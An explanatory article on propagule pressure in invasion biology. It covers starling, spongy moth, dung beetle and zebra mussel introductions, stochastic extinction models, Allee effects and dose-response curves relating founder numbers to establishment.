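# Propagule pressure as a predictor of whether introduced species establish

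## What propagule pressure means and how establishment is judged

Propagule pressure is the total number of individuals of a species that people introduce, across all releases, to a place where the species did not live before. Biologists use it to explain why some introduced species establish lasting populations while others disappear, and many consider it the best single predictor of the outcome.

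Introductions of the European starling to the United States have both succeeded and failed. According to Cooke (1928), in *The Spread of the European Starling in North America (to 1928)*, 80 starlings were released in New York's Central Park in April 1890 and 80 more the following March. For six years the birds bred only inside Greater New York, but by 1928 they ranged from Maine to the Mississippi. In Portland, Oregon, 20 pairs were released in May 1889. One or two pairs still nested there in 1901, but there were no later reports of them.

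The 160 birds released in New York established and the 40 released in Portland died out, as one would expect if numbers matter. But the counts are uncertain. Linda Hall Library's *Eugene Schieffelin*, a page on the man behind the New York releases, lists 60 birds in the first year and 40 in the second. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds in New Zealand* (Moulton and Cropper, 2014) lists 35 pairs for Portland, released in 1889 and 1892. With these counts, the difference is only 100 birds against 70. Even if the counts were certain, differences between the two places could also explain the outcomes.

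### Individuals, releases and species

An alien species is one that people have moved outside its natural range. (Usage varies: *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science*, an attempt to standardise the field's vocabulary, recommends "non-native" instead.) A propagule is any unit able to start a population, such as a seed, a pregnant female, a breeding pair or a group released together. Propagule size is the number of individuals in one release, and propagule number is the number of separate releases. If there are $I$ releases, with $N_1, N_2, \dots, N_I$ individuals in them, then

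$$\text{propagule pressure} = N_1 + N_2 + \dots + N_I.$$

By Cooke's figures, New York's starlings had a propagule number of 2, a propagule size of 80 in each introduction and a propagule pressure of 160. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) uses the three terms this way.

Sixteen releases of ten birds and two releases of 80 add up to the same total, but Simberloff (2009), in *The Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*, argues that their prospects differ. Larger releases mainly reduce the risk from chance deaths and failed broods in a small group, whereas repeated releases mainly reduce the risk from bad conditions that affect every individual at once. Simberloff therefore counts the pattern of arrivals in time and space as part of propagule pressure.

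Another broad definition comes from the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity. The glossary defines *propagule pressure*, which it also calls "introduction effort", to include the quality of the propagules as well as their quantity and frequency. Quality is a concern with historical releases. Moulton and Cropper describe the voyage of the *Matoaka*, which left England for New Zealand with 444 birds and arrived 94 days later with 166. The number shipped would be the wrong figure to use, but the number landed may also mislead because it counts half-starved birds the same as healthy ones.

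In 2009, Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn complained in *The more you introduce the more you get* that biologists had given "propagule pressure" at least three distinct meanings. They renamed one of these colonization pressure: the number of species introduced to a single location, whether or not they establish. Colonization pressure helps explain why a particular place has so many alien species, whereas propagule pressure helps explain why a particular species established.

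Moulton and Cropper's records of songbirds and their relatives, released between 1850 and 1900, show why the number of species that established should be compared with the number released. People released 27 species around Auckland and 11 around New York. Of these, 12 established around Auckland and 2 around New York, which are success rates of 44% and 18%. If Auckland had received only 11 species, its own rate would have given it about 5, so much of the sixfold difference in established species comes from how many species people released.

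The two pressures tend to rise together, because a busy port receives both more animals and more species, but they do not rise in proportion. Lockwood and colleagues simulated introductions as a simple sampling process and found a non-linear relation, presumably because each animal drawn from a pool is less likely to be a new species as more are drawn.

### The stages of an invasion

Plant ecologists used to describe an invasion as a series of barriers, and animal ecologists as a series of stages. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) placed the barriers within the stages, and IPBES has since adopted this scheme in its definition of *invasion stages*.

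During transport, a species crosses a geographic barrier. During introduction, it gets beyond captivity or cultivation, although many species skip this barrier, including marine animals that ships discharge into a new harbour with their ballast water. To establish, the individuals must survive and reproduce, usually several times. To spread, they must disperse, then survive and reproduce again in places increasingly unlike the release site.

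The budgerigar, an Australian parrot, has reached different points on this path in three places. In Britain it is a common cage bird, and those that escape soon die. On the island of Tresco, off Cornwall, a free-flying flock bred between 1972 and 1975, but apparently only because people gave it food and shelter. In Florida the species increased and spread fairly widely before declining for unknown reasons. Whether the budgerigar is a successful invader therefore depends on the place and date.

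The word "invasive" is also defined inconsistently. Blackburn and colleagues apply it to populations that disperse and reproduce at many sites, whether or not they cause harm, while the Convention on Biological Diversity and United States federal policy include harm in their definitions.

A cause can be decisive at one stage and irrelevant at the next. Budgerigars reach Britain because they are popular pets, but that popularity doesn't help an escaped bird survive there. Blackburn and colleagues' general rule is therefore to compare species that passed a stage with those that failed at the same stage. The biological control of *Mimosa pigra*, an invasive shrub in Australia, shows why this matters. Biologists formally assessed at least 45 species as possible enemies of the shrub, tested 32 of them in quarantine and released 14. If a researcher compared the agents that established with all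 45 candidates, the established ones would probably turn out to eat fewer kinds of plants, because officials are reluctant to release an insect that might attack other plants. That pattern would reflect the officials' caution, not what keeps an insect alive in the wild. To learn about establishment, the researcher has to compare successes and failures among the 14 released species.

Propagule pressure affects establishment most directly, because the population is then still about as small as it was at release. By January 1916, when a starling turned up in Ohio, beyond the Allegheny Mountains, it probably no longer mattered much whether the population had started with 160 birds or 100.

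### Scoring success and failure

Establishment means that a population sustains itself without further releases or human care. According to Blackburn and colleagues, a population can reproduce and still fail to establish if its average growth rate over many years (the geometric mean, which multiplies the yearly rates together) is negative.

Suppose a flock of 160 birds doubles in good years and falls to 40% of its size in bad years, and the two alternate. Because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, the flock loses a fifth of its birds every two years and shrinks to about 17 in twenty years, even though the ordinary average of 2 and 0.4 is 1.2, which suggests growth. An observer who came in the ninth year, a good one, would find about 130 birds, twice as many as the year before, and would very likely report a thriving colony. If someone added 30 birds after each bad year, the flock would settle at about 150 after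 each delivery and stay at that level as long as the deliveries continued. Without a record of those deliveries, it would look established, though it would die out if they stopped.

Most statistical studies reduce such histories to a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, and the result can depend on how long the population was observed. The people who released Portland's starlings reported that the birds had "increased remarkably well", and a researcher who relied on that report would have entered a 1. Moulton and Cropper enter a 0, because a later author described a starling seen in 1943 as the first ever recorded in Oregon, which suggests that the earlier population had died out. They also enter a 0 for the skylarks of Brooklyn, which settled on farmland in the late 1800s and died out as the city covered it. The skylarks could be considered either a failure to establish or an established population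 that lost its habitat. The number of birds released probably could not have prevented that loss, but the data do not distinguish this case from other failures.

Botanists and zoologists try to deal with this by requiring a population to last several generations before they call it established. The requirement helps, but some introduced populations have crashed long after they seemed secure. Moulton and Cropper mention low genetic diversity among the founders, changes in the landscape and rare events such as hurricanes as possible reasons.

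Some introductions left little or no record. Cooke knew of many early attempts to introduce starlings, the first apparently at West Chester, Pennsylvania, before 1850, but had no records showing how many there had been. For Cincinnati, one of the main American centres of bird releases, Moulton and Cropper found no numbers for any species. Such gaps can bias the result in either direction. If small failed releases tend to go unrecorded, small releases seem more successful than they were, and the advantage of large numbers seems weaker than it is. If chroniclers traced shipments more thoroughly for species that succeeded, the totals for those species are inflated relative to those for species that failed, and the advantage seems stronger than it is.

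### Rival explanations and the claim for numbers

Researchers sort the possible causes of establishment into three groups. Event-level factors belong to the particular release, and propagule pressure is the main one. Species-level factors, such as reproductive rate or a specialised diet, stay with the species wherever people take it. Location-level factors, such as climate or predators, belong to the place. Causes from different groups also combine, so a species can fail to establish even when neither it nor the place is unsuitable on its own. For example, *Sibinia fastigiata*, an insect released against *Mimosa pigra*, failed in Australia despite repeated releases, perhaps because the shrub flowers on a different schedule there than in its native range.

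The bird records include cases that seem to support explanations based on the species, the place and the release. House sparrows established at all eight of Moulton and Cropper's sites where they were introduced, while European robins failed at all eight of theirs, which suggests that the species matters. Song thrushes established at all six sites in Australia and New Zealand but at none of the three in the United States, which suggests that the place matters too. Blackburn and colleagues note that starlings failed in New York before they succeeded there. The species and the city were the same, so the difference presumably came from the release or from chance conditions that year.

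None of these comparisons is conclusive unless we know how many individuals people released. If they released sparrows by the hundred and robins by the dozen, an effect of release size would look like a difference between the species. This is the main reason biologists came to insist on knowing release numbers.

Researchers began studying propagule pressure rather late. Simberloff observes that most research on why introductions succeed had looked at the traits of species and the characteristics of sites. Work on the numbers released goes back at least to a 1975 study by Beirne, which *As the last straw breaks the laden camel's back* cites along with later research on animals by Veltman and colleagues. In the 1990s, Veltman's group and others studied birds introduced to New Zealand, where acclimatisation societies, clubs that imported foreign species, had left unusually good records of their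 releases. These studies repeatedly found that the species released in larger numbers had done better.

In their 2005 review, *The role of propagule pressure in explaining species invasion*, Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn noted that few features of invasions predicted anything consistently, and proposed propagule pressure as a key to why some introduced populations establish and others fail. Other biologists have cited the review more than 1,600 times. In a 2009 review, Simberloff added that a continuing supply of newcomers can also restore genetic diversity lost when a small group founds a population. By then some researchers were calling propagule pressure a "null model" for invasions, the baseline explanation to rule out before appealing to special traits or vulnerable places.

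Researchers make two claims about propagule pressure that are easy to confuse. The weaker claim is that, other things being equal, more founders make establishment more likely. Cassey and colleagues found a positive average effect when they pooled 56 studies, and few biologists would dispute that the effect is positive. The stronger claim is that the number released predicts establishment better than anything else, including the species and the place. Moulton and Cropper describe this as the general conclusion of many bird studies but reject it for the regions they examined. In the United States, several species failed after seemingly sufficient releases. The weaker claim could be true even if the stronger one is false. To test the stronger claim, researchers need introductions for which they know the number released, the species' traits and the local conditions, and historical records seldom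 supply all three.

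## Why small founding populations die out

A small founding population can die out even in a place that suits its species. Individual founders may die or fail to breed by chance, a harsh winter may kill them all, or there may be too few of them to find mates and fend off predators. A larger release protects well against individual bad luck and the problems of low numbers, but hardly at all against a harsh winter.

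### Chance births and deaths

Demographic stochasticity is chance variation between individuals in survival and reproduction. Melbourne, in *Demographic stochasticity*, traces its effect to individuals coming in whole units, so an animal either has a chick or it doesn't. In a population of thousands these chance differences nearly cancel out, but among a handful of founders they may not. If each founder is equally likely to be male or female, five founders have a 1 in 16 chance of all being the same sex, and ten have a 1 in 512 chance.

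The simplest model ignores sex, so any individual can reproduce alone. Each individual gives birth at rate $b$ and dies at rate $d$, independently of the others, and the rates never change. Meerson and Ovaskainen (2013), in *Immigration-extinction dynamics of stochastic populations*, derive the chance of extinction from these assumptions in a few lines. Let $p_n$ be the probability that a population of $n$ individuals eventually dies out. The next event is either a birth, which takes the population to $n+1$, or a death, which takes it to $n-1$. Because every individual has the same rates, the next event is a birth with probability $b/(b+d)$ and a death with probability $d/(b+d)$, whatever $n$ is. Therefore

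$$p_n = \frac{d}{b+d}\,p_{n-1} + \frac{b}{b+d}\,p_{n+1}.$$

When $b$ and $d$ differ, every solution of this equation has the form $p_n = C_1 + C_2\,(d/b)^n$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. A population of zero is already extinct, so $p_0 = 1$. If $b$ is greater than $d$, the risk must also fade to nothing as $n$ grows, which leaves $C_1 = 0$ and $C_2 = 1$:

$$p_n = \left(\frac{d}{b}\right)^n.$$

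Each founder starts a family line that dies out with probability $d/b$, and the population disappears only if all $n$ lines die out.

Suppose the birth rate is $b = 1.2$ and the death rate is $d = 1.0$ per year. A single founder's line dies out with probability 1/1.2, or about 83%. The probability that a population dies out falls to 16% with ten founders and 1% with twenty-five. Each extra founder reduces the risk by less than the one before. An eleventh reduces it by almost three percentage points, and a twenty-sixth by less than 0.2 points.

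The risk depends on how widely a population fluctuates as well as on its average growth. Palamara, Carrara and colleagues explain in *The effects of demographic stochasticity and parameter uncertainty* (2016) that the difference between the birth and death rates determines a population's average path, while their sum determines how widely it fluctuates. A species with $b = 2.2$ and $d = 2.0$ grows just as fast on average as the one above, but ten founders fail 39% of the time instead of 16%, because more of them die before the population has had time to grow.

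If $b$ is not above $d$, the population is certain to die out, however large the release. When $d$ exceeds $b$, the term $(d/b)^n$ grows without limit as $n$ rises. A probability must be between 0 and 1, so $C_2$ must be zero, which leaves $p_n = 1$ for every $n$. (When $b$ equals $d$, the general solution becomes $C_1 + C_2 n$, and the same argument applies.) A larger release only delays extinction. After $t$ years the average population size is $n e^{(b-d)t}$, a standard result that *Extinction times for a birth-death process with weak competition* (2012) also uses. With $b = 1.0$ and $d = 1.2$, a release of 1,000 shrinks to an average of one individual in about 35 years, and a release of 10,000 in about 46.

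In the model, a successful population grows forever, but food or space limits the growth of real populations. With such limits, every population eventually dies out, though this can take a very long time. Meerson and Ovaskainen consider a population whose births outnumber deaths two to one while it is small, and which levels off at about 50 individuals. In constant conditions, it lasts on average about 1.6 million times as long as one individual's life. In practice, then, $(d/b)^n$ is the chance that a population dies out before it has had time to grow.

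This mathematics began with a Victorian worry that aristocratic surnames were dying out. Some people blamed the comforts of upper-class life, but Francis Galton suspected that chance could be responsible. He and the mathematician Henry Watson published a solution in 1874, though according to Melbourne, nobody solved the problem correctly until Johan Steffensen did in 1930. A year later, Alfred Lotka applied Steffensen's solution to US census data and estimated that a male line had an 88% chance of dying out.

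### Shared bad years and disasters

The formula multiplies the founders' risks together, which is correct only if their fates are independent. But birds released in the same park share the same winters and food. Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, therefore distinguishes demographic stochasticity from environmental variation, which raises or lowers every individual's chances at once.

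Demographic accidents average out as a population grows. They add a variance of $V_1/N$ to its yearly growth rate, where $N$ is the population size and $V_1$ measures how much individuals differ in their success. Environmental variation adds an amount $V_e$ that stays the same however large the population is. It also lowers growth over the long run. If $\bar r$ is the average growth rate, Lande shows that the long-run rate is

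$$\tilde r = \bar r - \frac{V_e}{2}.$$

This is why the flock that alternately doubled and fell to 40% of its size shrank over the years.

In nature, environmental variation often reduces long-run growth only slightly. *Parsing propagule pressure* cites a median environmental variance ($V_e$) of 0.055 across 35 bird populations. With an average growth rate of 0.2, that would reduce long-run growth to about 0.17. But if $V_e$ were above 0.4, long-run growth would be negative, and extra founders would only delay extinction.

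Even when growth is positive, a large release may protect a population less against bad years than against individual bad luck. *Pace and parity predict the short‐term persistence of small plant populations* reports simulations that tested this. Raising the founding number by one standard deviation cut the odds of extinction by 78% when only demographic chance operated and by 68% when only environmental variation did. The difference is in the expected direction, but the cut was 90% when both operated, so their effects don't combine in any simple way.

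A disaster that kills everyone sets a hard limit. Suppose that a flood or fire has probability $c$ of wiping out all the founders and their offspring before they have spread beyond its reach. To establish, the population must escape the disaster and also survive its own bad luck:

$$P(\text{establishment}) = (1-c)\left[1-\left(\frac{d}{b}\right)^n\right] \le 1-c.$$

*Invasion rate versus diversity in population dynamics with catastrophes* (2020) uses the same multiplication in a model where catastrophes strike at a steady rate. If one comes every twenty years on average and the population remains exposed for seven years, $c$ is about 30%. With the earlier birth and death rates, ten founders have a 59% chance of establishing, twenty-five have a 69% chance and a thousand have a 70% chance, which is the upper limit for any number of founders.

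The ceiling exists only because this disaster kills every founder. If a severe frost always followed the release instead, and each founder independently had a 10% chance of surviving it, 25 founders would die out with probability 66%, but 500 would almost certainly leave enough survivors to start again. Releasing more birds is therefore a good response to a frost that kills 90% of them, but if a flood would kill every bird at the site, it would make more sense to release some of them elsewhere.

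### Allee effects

In many species, individuals survive or reproduce less well when their population is small or sparse. This is called an Allee effect, and the models described so far do not include it.

The most obvious cause is failure to find a mate. *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species* models this for the spongy moth, a Eurasian forest pest that has invaded North America. If males search independently, the chance that none of them finds a particular female is $e^{-\lambda m}$, where $m$ is the number of males and $\lambda$ measures how easily one male finds her. With $\lambda = 0.2$, five males leave 37% of females unmated, while twenty leave only 2%. Plants have a similar problem when too little pollen reaches isolated flowers. *Reconstructing Local Population Dynamics in Noisy Metapopulations* lists this cause alongside the minimum group size that some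 social species need.

Small groups may also lose their defences. Tobin, Robinet and colleagues (2009), in *The role of Allee effects in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L.), invasions*, give the example of pine sawfly larvae, which live in groups and regurgitate resin when disturbed. Such defences probably work better when many larvae take part. Animals that don't defend themselves can also be safer in large groups. If the local predators can eat 50 insects in a season, they can eat an entire colony of 40 but only 1% of a colony of 5,000.

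Other species need large groups to feed. Spruce bark beetles overwhelm a tree's defences by attacking in large numbers, and a few beetles on their own may fail. Tobin and colleagues report that US port inspectors intercepted this species 286 times between 1985 and 2001, yet it had not established in North America when they wrote. This fits an Allee effect but is weak evidence for one, since interceptions do not show how many beetles got past the inspectors. *Invasion dynamics with vanishing fitness for a quasi-critical birth-death process* (2026) analyses a theoretical population in which a lone individual's birth rate barely exceeds its death rate. In this model, cooperation that lowers the death rate raises the probability of a successful invasion to a higher order of magnitude.

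A handicap of this kind doesn't necessarily make a population shrink, because animals in a sparse population also compete less for food, which may make up for the missed matings. Biologists therefore distinguish weak Allee effects from strong ones. *Pushed beyond the brink* defines the two by whether individuals still replace themselves, on average, at very low density. Under a weak effect they do, although small populations grow more slowly than they otherwise would. Under a strong effect, individuals fail to replace themselves when the population is below a critical density.

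Meerson and Ovaskainen add a strong effect to their model by reducing each individual's birth rate from $b$ to

$$\frac{b}{1 + n_0/n},$$

where $n$ is the current population size and $n_0$ sets the strength of the effect. Births equal deaths when $n = n_0/(b/d - 1)$. With $b = 1.2$, $d = 1.0$ and $n_0 = 4$, that threshold is 20 individuals. At a size of 5 the birth rate is only 0.67, well below the death rate, whereas at 50 it is 1.11.

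The Allee effect greatly reduces the chance that a small release establishes. Five founders have a 1% chance, compared with 60% without the effect. For 20 founders the chance is 37% instead of 97%, and for 50 it is 96% instead of nearly 100%. *Genetic diversity in introduced populations with Allee effect* (2013) describes the same pattern, in which the probability of success rises sharply around the critical size but is still lower than it would be without the effect, even in populations somewhat above that size.

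The threshold marks where the average trend changes direction, so chance can still move a population across it. In this example, ten founders, half the threshold number, succeed 7% of the time. Wittmann, Gabriel and Metzler (2013), in *Population genetic consequences of the Allee effect*, point out that people introduce many species repeatedly to the same place, so one population may eventually get past the threshold by chance. Where family sizes vary a lot, the populations that succeed tend to grow past the threshold quickly.

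Bad years can also create a threshold where there was none. *Pushed beyond the brink* proves that environmental variation can turn a weak Allee effect into a strong one. For example, if a small population grows by only 0.02 a year on average because mates are scarce, and $V_e$ has the typical bird value of 0.055, Lande's formula gives a long-run growth rate of 0.02 − 0.0275, which is negative. A larger population, whose members find mates easily, would still grow.

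### The spongy moth in North America

Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* that biologists have measured few Allee effects in nature. The spongy moth, called the gypsy moth in older papers, is a well-documented exception. The French lithographer Étienne Léopold Trouvelot brought egg masses to Medford, Massachusetts, in 1869, and caterpillars apparently escaped when a storm tore the netting in his backyard. By 2009 the moth occupied about a third of its suitable habitat in North America.

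Male and female gypsy moths can easily miss each other. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* explains that females of this strain cannot fly, adults live for only a few days, and males find females by scent. Males also tend to emerge slightly earlier, so some have wandered off by the time the females appear. Tobin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tethered unmated females to trees in areas with different densities of males and checked them after 24 hours. Almost all the females had mated where males were plentiful, but few had where males were scarce.

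Small colonies often fail. In Washington State, where the moth has not established, scent-baited traps revealed 192 possible colonies between 1974 and 1996. Of these, 162 died out without any attempt to control them, 123 of them within a year of detection. Where traps had caught at most two moths each, 80% of colonies failed. The failure rate was 75% at three or four moths per trap and 50% at five or six, and above that almost every colony established. These figures don't prove an Allee effect, because demographic chance alone would make small colonies fail more often. The tethering experiment strengthens the case for one by showing the mechanism.

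In *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation*, Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues (2007) estimated the threshold, which they defined as the density at which a local population had an even chance of at least maintaining its numbers. They used catches from a large grid of traps along the edge of the moth's range to estimate its density in cells of 5 by 5 kilometres, then compared each cell from one year to the next between 1996 and 2004.

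In Wisconsin the threshold was 2.2 moths per trap, compared with 20.7 in West Virginia, Virginia and North Carolina. Ohio, Indiana and Illinois had no threshold, because populations at every density were more likely to shrink than to hold steady. That could mean a very strong Allee effect, or that the region has too few of the trees the moth prefers. The threshold also changed over time, and in Wisconsin the Allee effect nearly vanished in some years.

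A colony of ten moths per trap would therefore probably grow in Wisconsin and shrink in Virginia. The reason is uncertain. In the 2007 study, the link between male density and mating success looked similar across regions, as did predation by small mammals, so neither explained the difference. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* attributes it to differences in how far males disperse, which would change how many remain near the females.

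Pest managers exploit the threshold. Liebhold and Bascompte (2003), in *The Allee effect, stochastic dynamics and the eradication of alien species*, fitted a model to records of isolated colonies and found that killing a little over 80% of the moths should easily eradicate a colony that is still small, because the survivors are too sparse to recover. Managers can also eradicate a sparse colony without killing any moths, by scattering flakes of synthetic scent from aircraft so that males cannot find the females.

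Inbreeding can also harm a small founding population, though it does not always prevent the population from growing. Relatives soon have to mate with one another, which can expose harmful genes, and low genetic diversity leaves the population less able to adapt. The North American moths multiplied rapidly even though they descend from a few egg masses and still had very little genetic diversity a century later. *The spread of non‐native species* concludes that the effect depends on the species and its circumstances, and that it matters less for organisms such as the marbled crayfish, which reproduces without mating. The damage may also take time to appear. In *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, Vercken, Vincent and colleagues (2013) found that laboratory populations of a tiny parasitic wasp went extinct only after a delay, which may be a sign of inbreeding.

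### Risks at 5, 50 and 500 founders

How much each cause matters depends on the size of the release. The table gives the probability of extinction for a species with $b = 1.2$ and $d = 1.0$, first from demographic chance alone and then with one other danger added.

| Founders | Demographic chance alone | With a strong Allee effect (threshold of 20) | With a 30% risk of a disaster that kills all |
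|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 99% | 58% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 4% | 30% |
| 500 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 30% |

With 5 founders, demographic chance is a serious danger even in a good habitat, and a strong Allee effect makes failure almost certain. With 50, demographic chance almost never causes extinction, and the Allee effect is small because the release is well above the threshold. If the threshold were 100, the Allee effect would still be the main danger. With 500 founders, nearly all the remaining risk comes from disasters or from a habitat where deaths outnumber births.

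As the number of founders rises, ordinary bad years become more important relative to demographic chance. In this model the demographic variance $V_1$ is $b + d$, or 2.2. Divided by 5 founders, it is 0.44, eight times the typical environmental variance of 0.055 in birds. The two are equal at 40 founders, and at 500 the environmental variance is more than twelve times as large. According to Melbourne, demographic chance often becomes negligible at around 100 individuals, but this threshold varies by several orders of magnitude between populations.

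The number released can be a poor guide to Allee effects, because a moth can mate only with moths close enough to find it. Five hundred moths scattered over a forest may find too few mates for their population to grow, even when fifty around a single tree would find enough.

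## How establishment probability rises with the number of founders

Biologists describe the effect of founder numbers with a dose-response curve, which gives the probability of establishment for each number of founders. The name comes from toxicology, where the dose is a quantity of poison and the response is harm. Drake and Lodge, in *Allee effects, propagule pressure and the probability of establishment*, argue that managers could use both kinds of curve in the same way to set limits. Because every population with limited resources dies out eventually, they define the response as the probability that a population reaches a nuisance size, set at 100 in their calculations, before it falls to one individual.

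Gertzen et al. (2011) observe that the curve relating establishment probability to the number of founders is simple in concept, but that researchers have rarely measured it. Biologists therefore rely on equations with one or two unknown constants, which they can estimate from a list of successful and failed releases.

### The simplest curve

Let $p$ be the probability that a single founder leaves a lasting line of descendants, which is $1-d/b$ in the birth-death model. If the fates of all $N$ founders are independent, as in that model, the probability that the population establishes is

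$$P = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

Written this way, the equation does not require anyone to know the birth and death rates.

Leung, Drake and Lodge (2004), in *Predicting invasions*, built their model of establishment from this equation. If we define $a = -\ln(1-p)$, which is close to $p$ when $p$ is small, the same curve becomes

$$P = 1-e^{-aN}.$$

With $a = 0.05$, each founder has just under a 5% chance of establishing a population. Ten founders then establish 39% of the time, 20 founders 63%, 50 founders 92% and 100 founders more than 99%. The curve is steepest at the start and flattens as it approaches 1. In this model, a large enough release is almost certain to establish, however small $p$ is, unless $p = 0$.

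### Differences between places

The simplest curve assumes that $p$ is the same for every release. Suppose instead that 40% of release sites are too cold for the species, so that $p = 0$ there, and that $p = 0.05$ at the rest. Across all sites, 24% of releases with 10 founders succeed, as do 55% of those with 50. The success rate never exceeds 60%, however many founders are released.

Sites usually differ by degrees. Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying invasion risk*, therefore let $p$ vary between releases according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Averaging the simplest curve over this distribution gives

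$$P = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\ \beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is a standard mathematical function called the beta function. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine the average value of $p$, which is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and how widely it varies.

If the probability $p$ that a single founder establishes a population is 10% at every site, ten founders have a 65% chance of establishing and 100 are almost certain to. If $p$ still averages 10% but varies widely among sites (a beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.9$), the chance is 26% for ten founders, 41% for 100 and only 53% for 1,000, because $p$ is close to zero at most sites and high at a few. The curve keeps rising, but over any realistic range of releases it seems to level off well below 1.

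Duncan and colleagues fitted equations of this kind to releases of birds and of a psyllid, a small sap-sucking insect used to control a weed. They chose the constants that made the recorded successes and failures most probable. About 20% of releases of two psyllids succeeded. If founders were independent and all sites equally good, each psyllid must have had about an 11% chance of founding a population, and roughly 95% of releases of about 30 should have succeeded. Only 60% did, and even releases of about 90 succeeded only 80% of the time.

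The bird data came from historical introductions around the world. Duncan and colleagues concluded that variation between environments probably affects most data of this kind, and that unfavourable environments are often the major cause of failure. They reasoned that chance deaths and Allee effects mainly threaten small releases, so when large releases keep failing, something else must be the cause. A fitted spread in $p$ cannot identify that cause, which could be a poor site, a bad year or a shipment of sick birds.

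Australia's dung beetle releases provide more direct evidence, because climate records exist for the sites. Between 1969 and 1984, a government research agency released dung beetles across the continent to break down cattle dung. Duncan (2016) analysed two of the species in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*. The agency had screened the beetles for parasites and diseases and released them where dung was plentiful, so climate is a more likely explanation for why some releases failed.

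*Onthophagus gazella* established in 223 of 293 releases, which ranged from 53 to 7,380 beetles. The number released hardly predicted whether a release would succeed, but the temperature in the wettest three months of the year predicted it very well: all 37 releases at sites that averaged below 15°C in those months failed, and all 172 at sites that averaged above 25°C succeeded. The best-fitting beta distribution had two peaks, one near $p = 0$ and one near $p = 1$.

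The number released mattered much more for *Onitis alexis*, which established in 46 of 98 releases. Its $p$ averaged 0.0019 and varied little between sites. At that average, 100 beetles have a 17% chance of establishing and 1,000 have an 85% chance. The simplest curve fitted these releases about as well as the version with varying $p$, although neither predicted individual outcomes well.

Duncan points out that the contrast depends partly on the release sizes tested. If the agency had released *O. gazella* in groups of five, the number released might have affected establishment in that species too.

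### S-shaped curves

An Allee effect changes the lower end of the curve. When individuals do worse in small groups, $p$ itself rises with the number of founders, so doubling a small release can more than double its chance. Leung and colleagues represent this with one more constant, $c$:

$$P = 1-e^{-aN^c}.$$

When $c = 1$, this reduces to the simplest curve. When $c$ is greater than 1, the curve starts almost flat, rises steeply and then levels off, in an S shape.

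A curve with $a = 0.05$ and $c = 1$ and an S-shaped curve with $a = 0.0025$ and $c = 2$ both give 20 founders a 63% chance of establishing. With five founders, the chance is 22% on the first curve and 6% on the S-shaped one, while with 50 it is 92% and 99.8%. The value of $a$ has to change along with $c$. If $a$ stayed at 0.05 while $c$ rose to 2, ten founders would have a 99% chance instead of 39%, so the higher $c$, which is supposed to represent a handicap, would have helped them. For this reason, *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, a chapter in a National Academies report on ballast water, states that the two constants must be estimated together.

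Leung and colleagues tested the equation on zebra mussels, which boats carry between lakes. They fitted it to records of which of 1,589 inland Michigan lakes had mussels between 1992 and 1996, using estimated boat traffic as a proxy for the number of mussels arriving. The fit indicated an Allee effect. They then compared the model's predictions with invasions from 1997 to 2001, which they had not used in the fitting. With the Allee effect included, the average predicted risk was four times as high for lakes that became invaded as for lakes that did not, compared with twice as high without it.

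Lakes with little boat traffic were invaded less often than the simplest curve predicts. This is good evidence that an S-shaped curve improves predictions, but weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the pattern could result from a scarcity of mates or from an error in estimating the number of mussels introduced from boat traffic.

An S shape can also be hard to detect. In Drake and Lodge's model, a steady supply of newcomers rescues small populations, and when enough arrive, the curve looks much as it would without an Allee effect. Variation between sites flattens the curve, which can mask the steepening caused by an Allee effect. Duncan warns that the equations fitted to the dung beetle data can detect an Allee effect only where environmental variation is weak. The data also included almost no releases of fewer than 50 beetles, the sizes at which an Allee effect would be strongest.

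### The slope in experiments and in the field

Cassey and colleagues estimated the curve directly by combining 14 experimental relationships from 11 studies, nine of them on invertebrates and five on vertebrates. Researchers in these studies set up populations of different sizes and recorded which ones still existed after a fixed period longer than one generation. Cassey and colleagues used logistic regression, which works with the odds of success, $P/(1-P)$:

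$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ was 2.41, so the odds of establishment rose by a factor of $e^{2.41} \approx 11.1$ (95% interval 7.0 to 18.5) for each tenfold increase in founders. The average curve was steepest between 10 and 100 founders. The experiments differed in their overall success rates, but Cassey and colleagues found no evidence that their slopes differed.

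The slope is shallower for historical bird releases. *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* covers 832 introductions and reports a slope of 0.96, which means that a tenfold rise in founders multiplies the odds of establishment by only 2.6.

Suppose ten founders have a 30% chance of establishing, which is odds of 0.43. On the experimental slope, increasing the number to 100 multiplies the odds by 11.1, to about 4.8, which is a probability of 83%. On the bird slope, the odds rise to about 1.1, a probability of 53%. The table also includes the simplest equation for comparison.

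| Founders | Simplest equation | Experimental slope (2.41) | Bird slope (0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 97% | 83% | 53% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 98% | 75% |

A mixture of good and bad places could produce most of the difference between the two slopes. Suppose half of all introductions go to places where 10 founders have an even chance of establishing, and half to places where it takes 1,000 founders to have the same chance. Within each kind of place, the curve has the experimental slope of 2.41. Across all introductions, however, success rises only from about 25% with 10 founders to 50% with 100 and 75% with 1,000, a slope of about 1.1. Experimenters avoid this flattening by keeping conditions similar for every group size.

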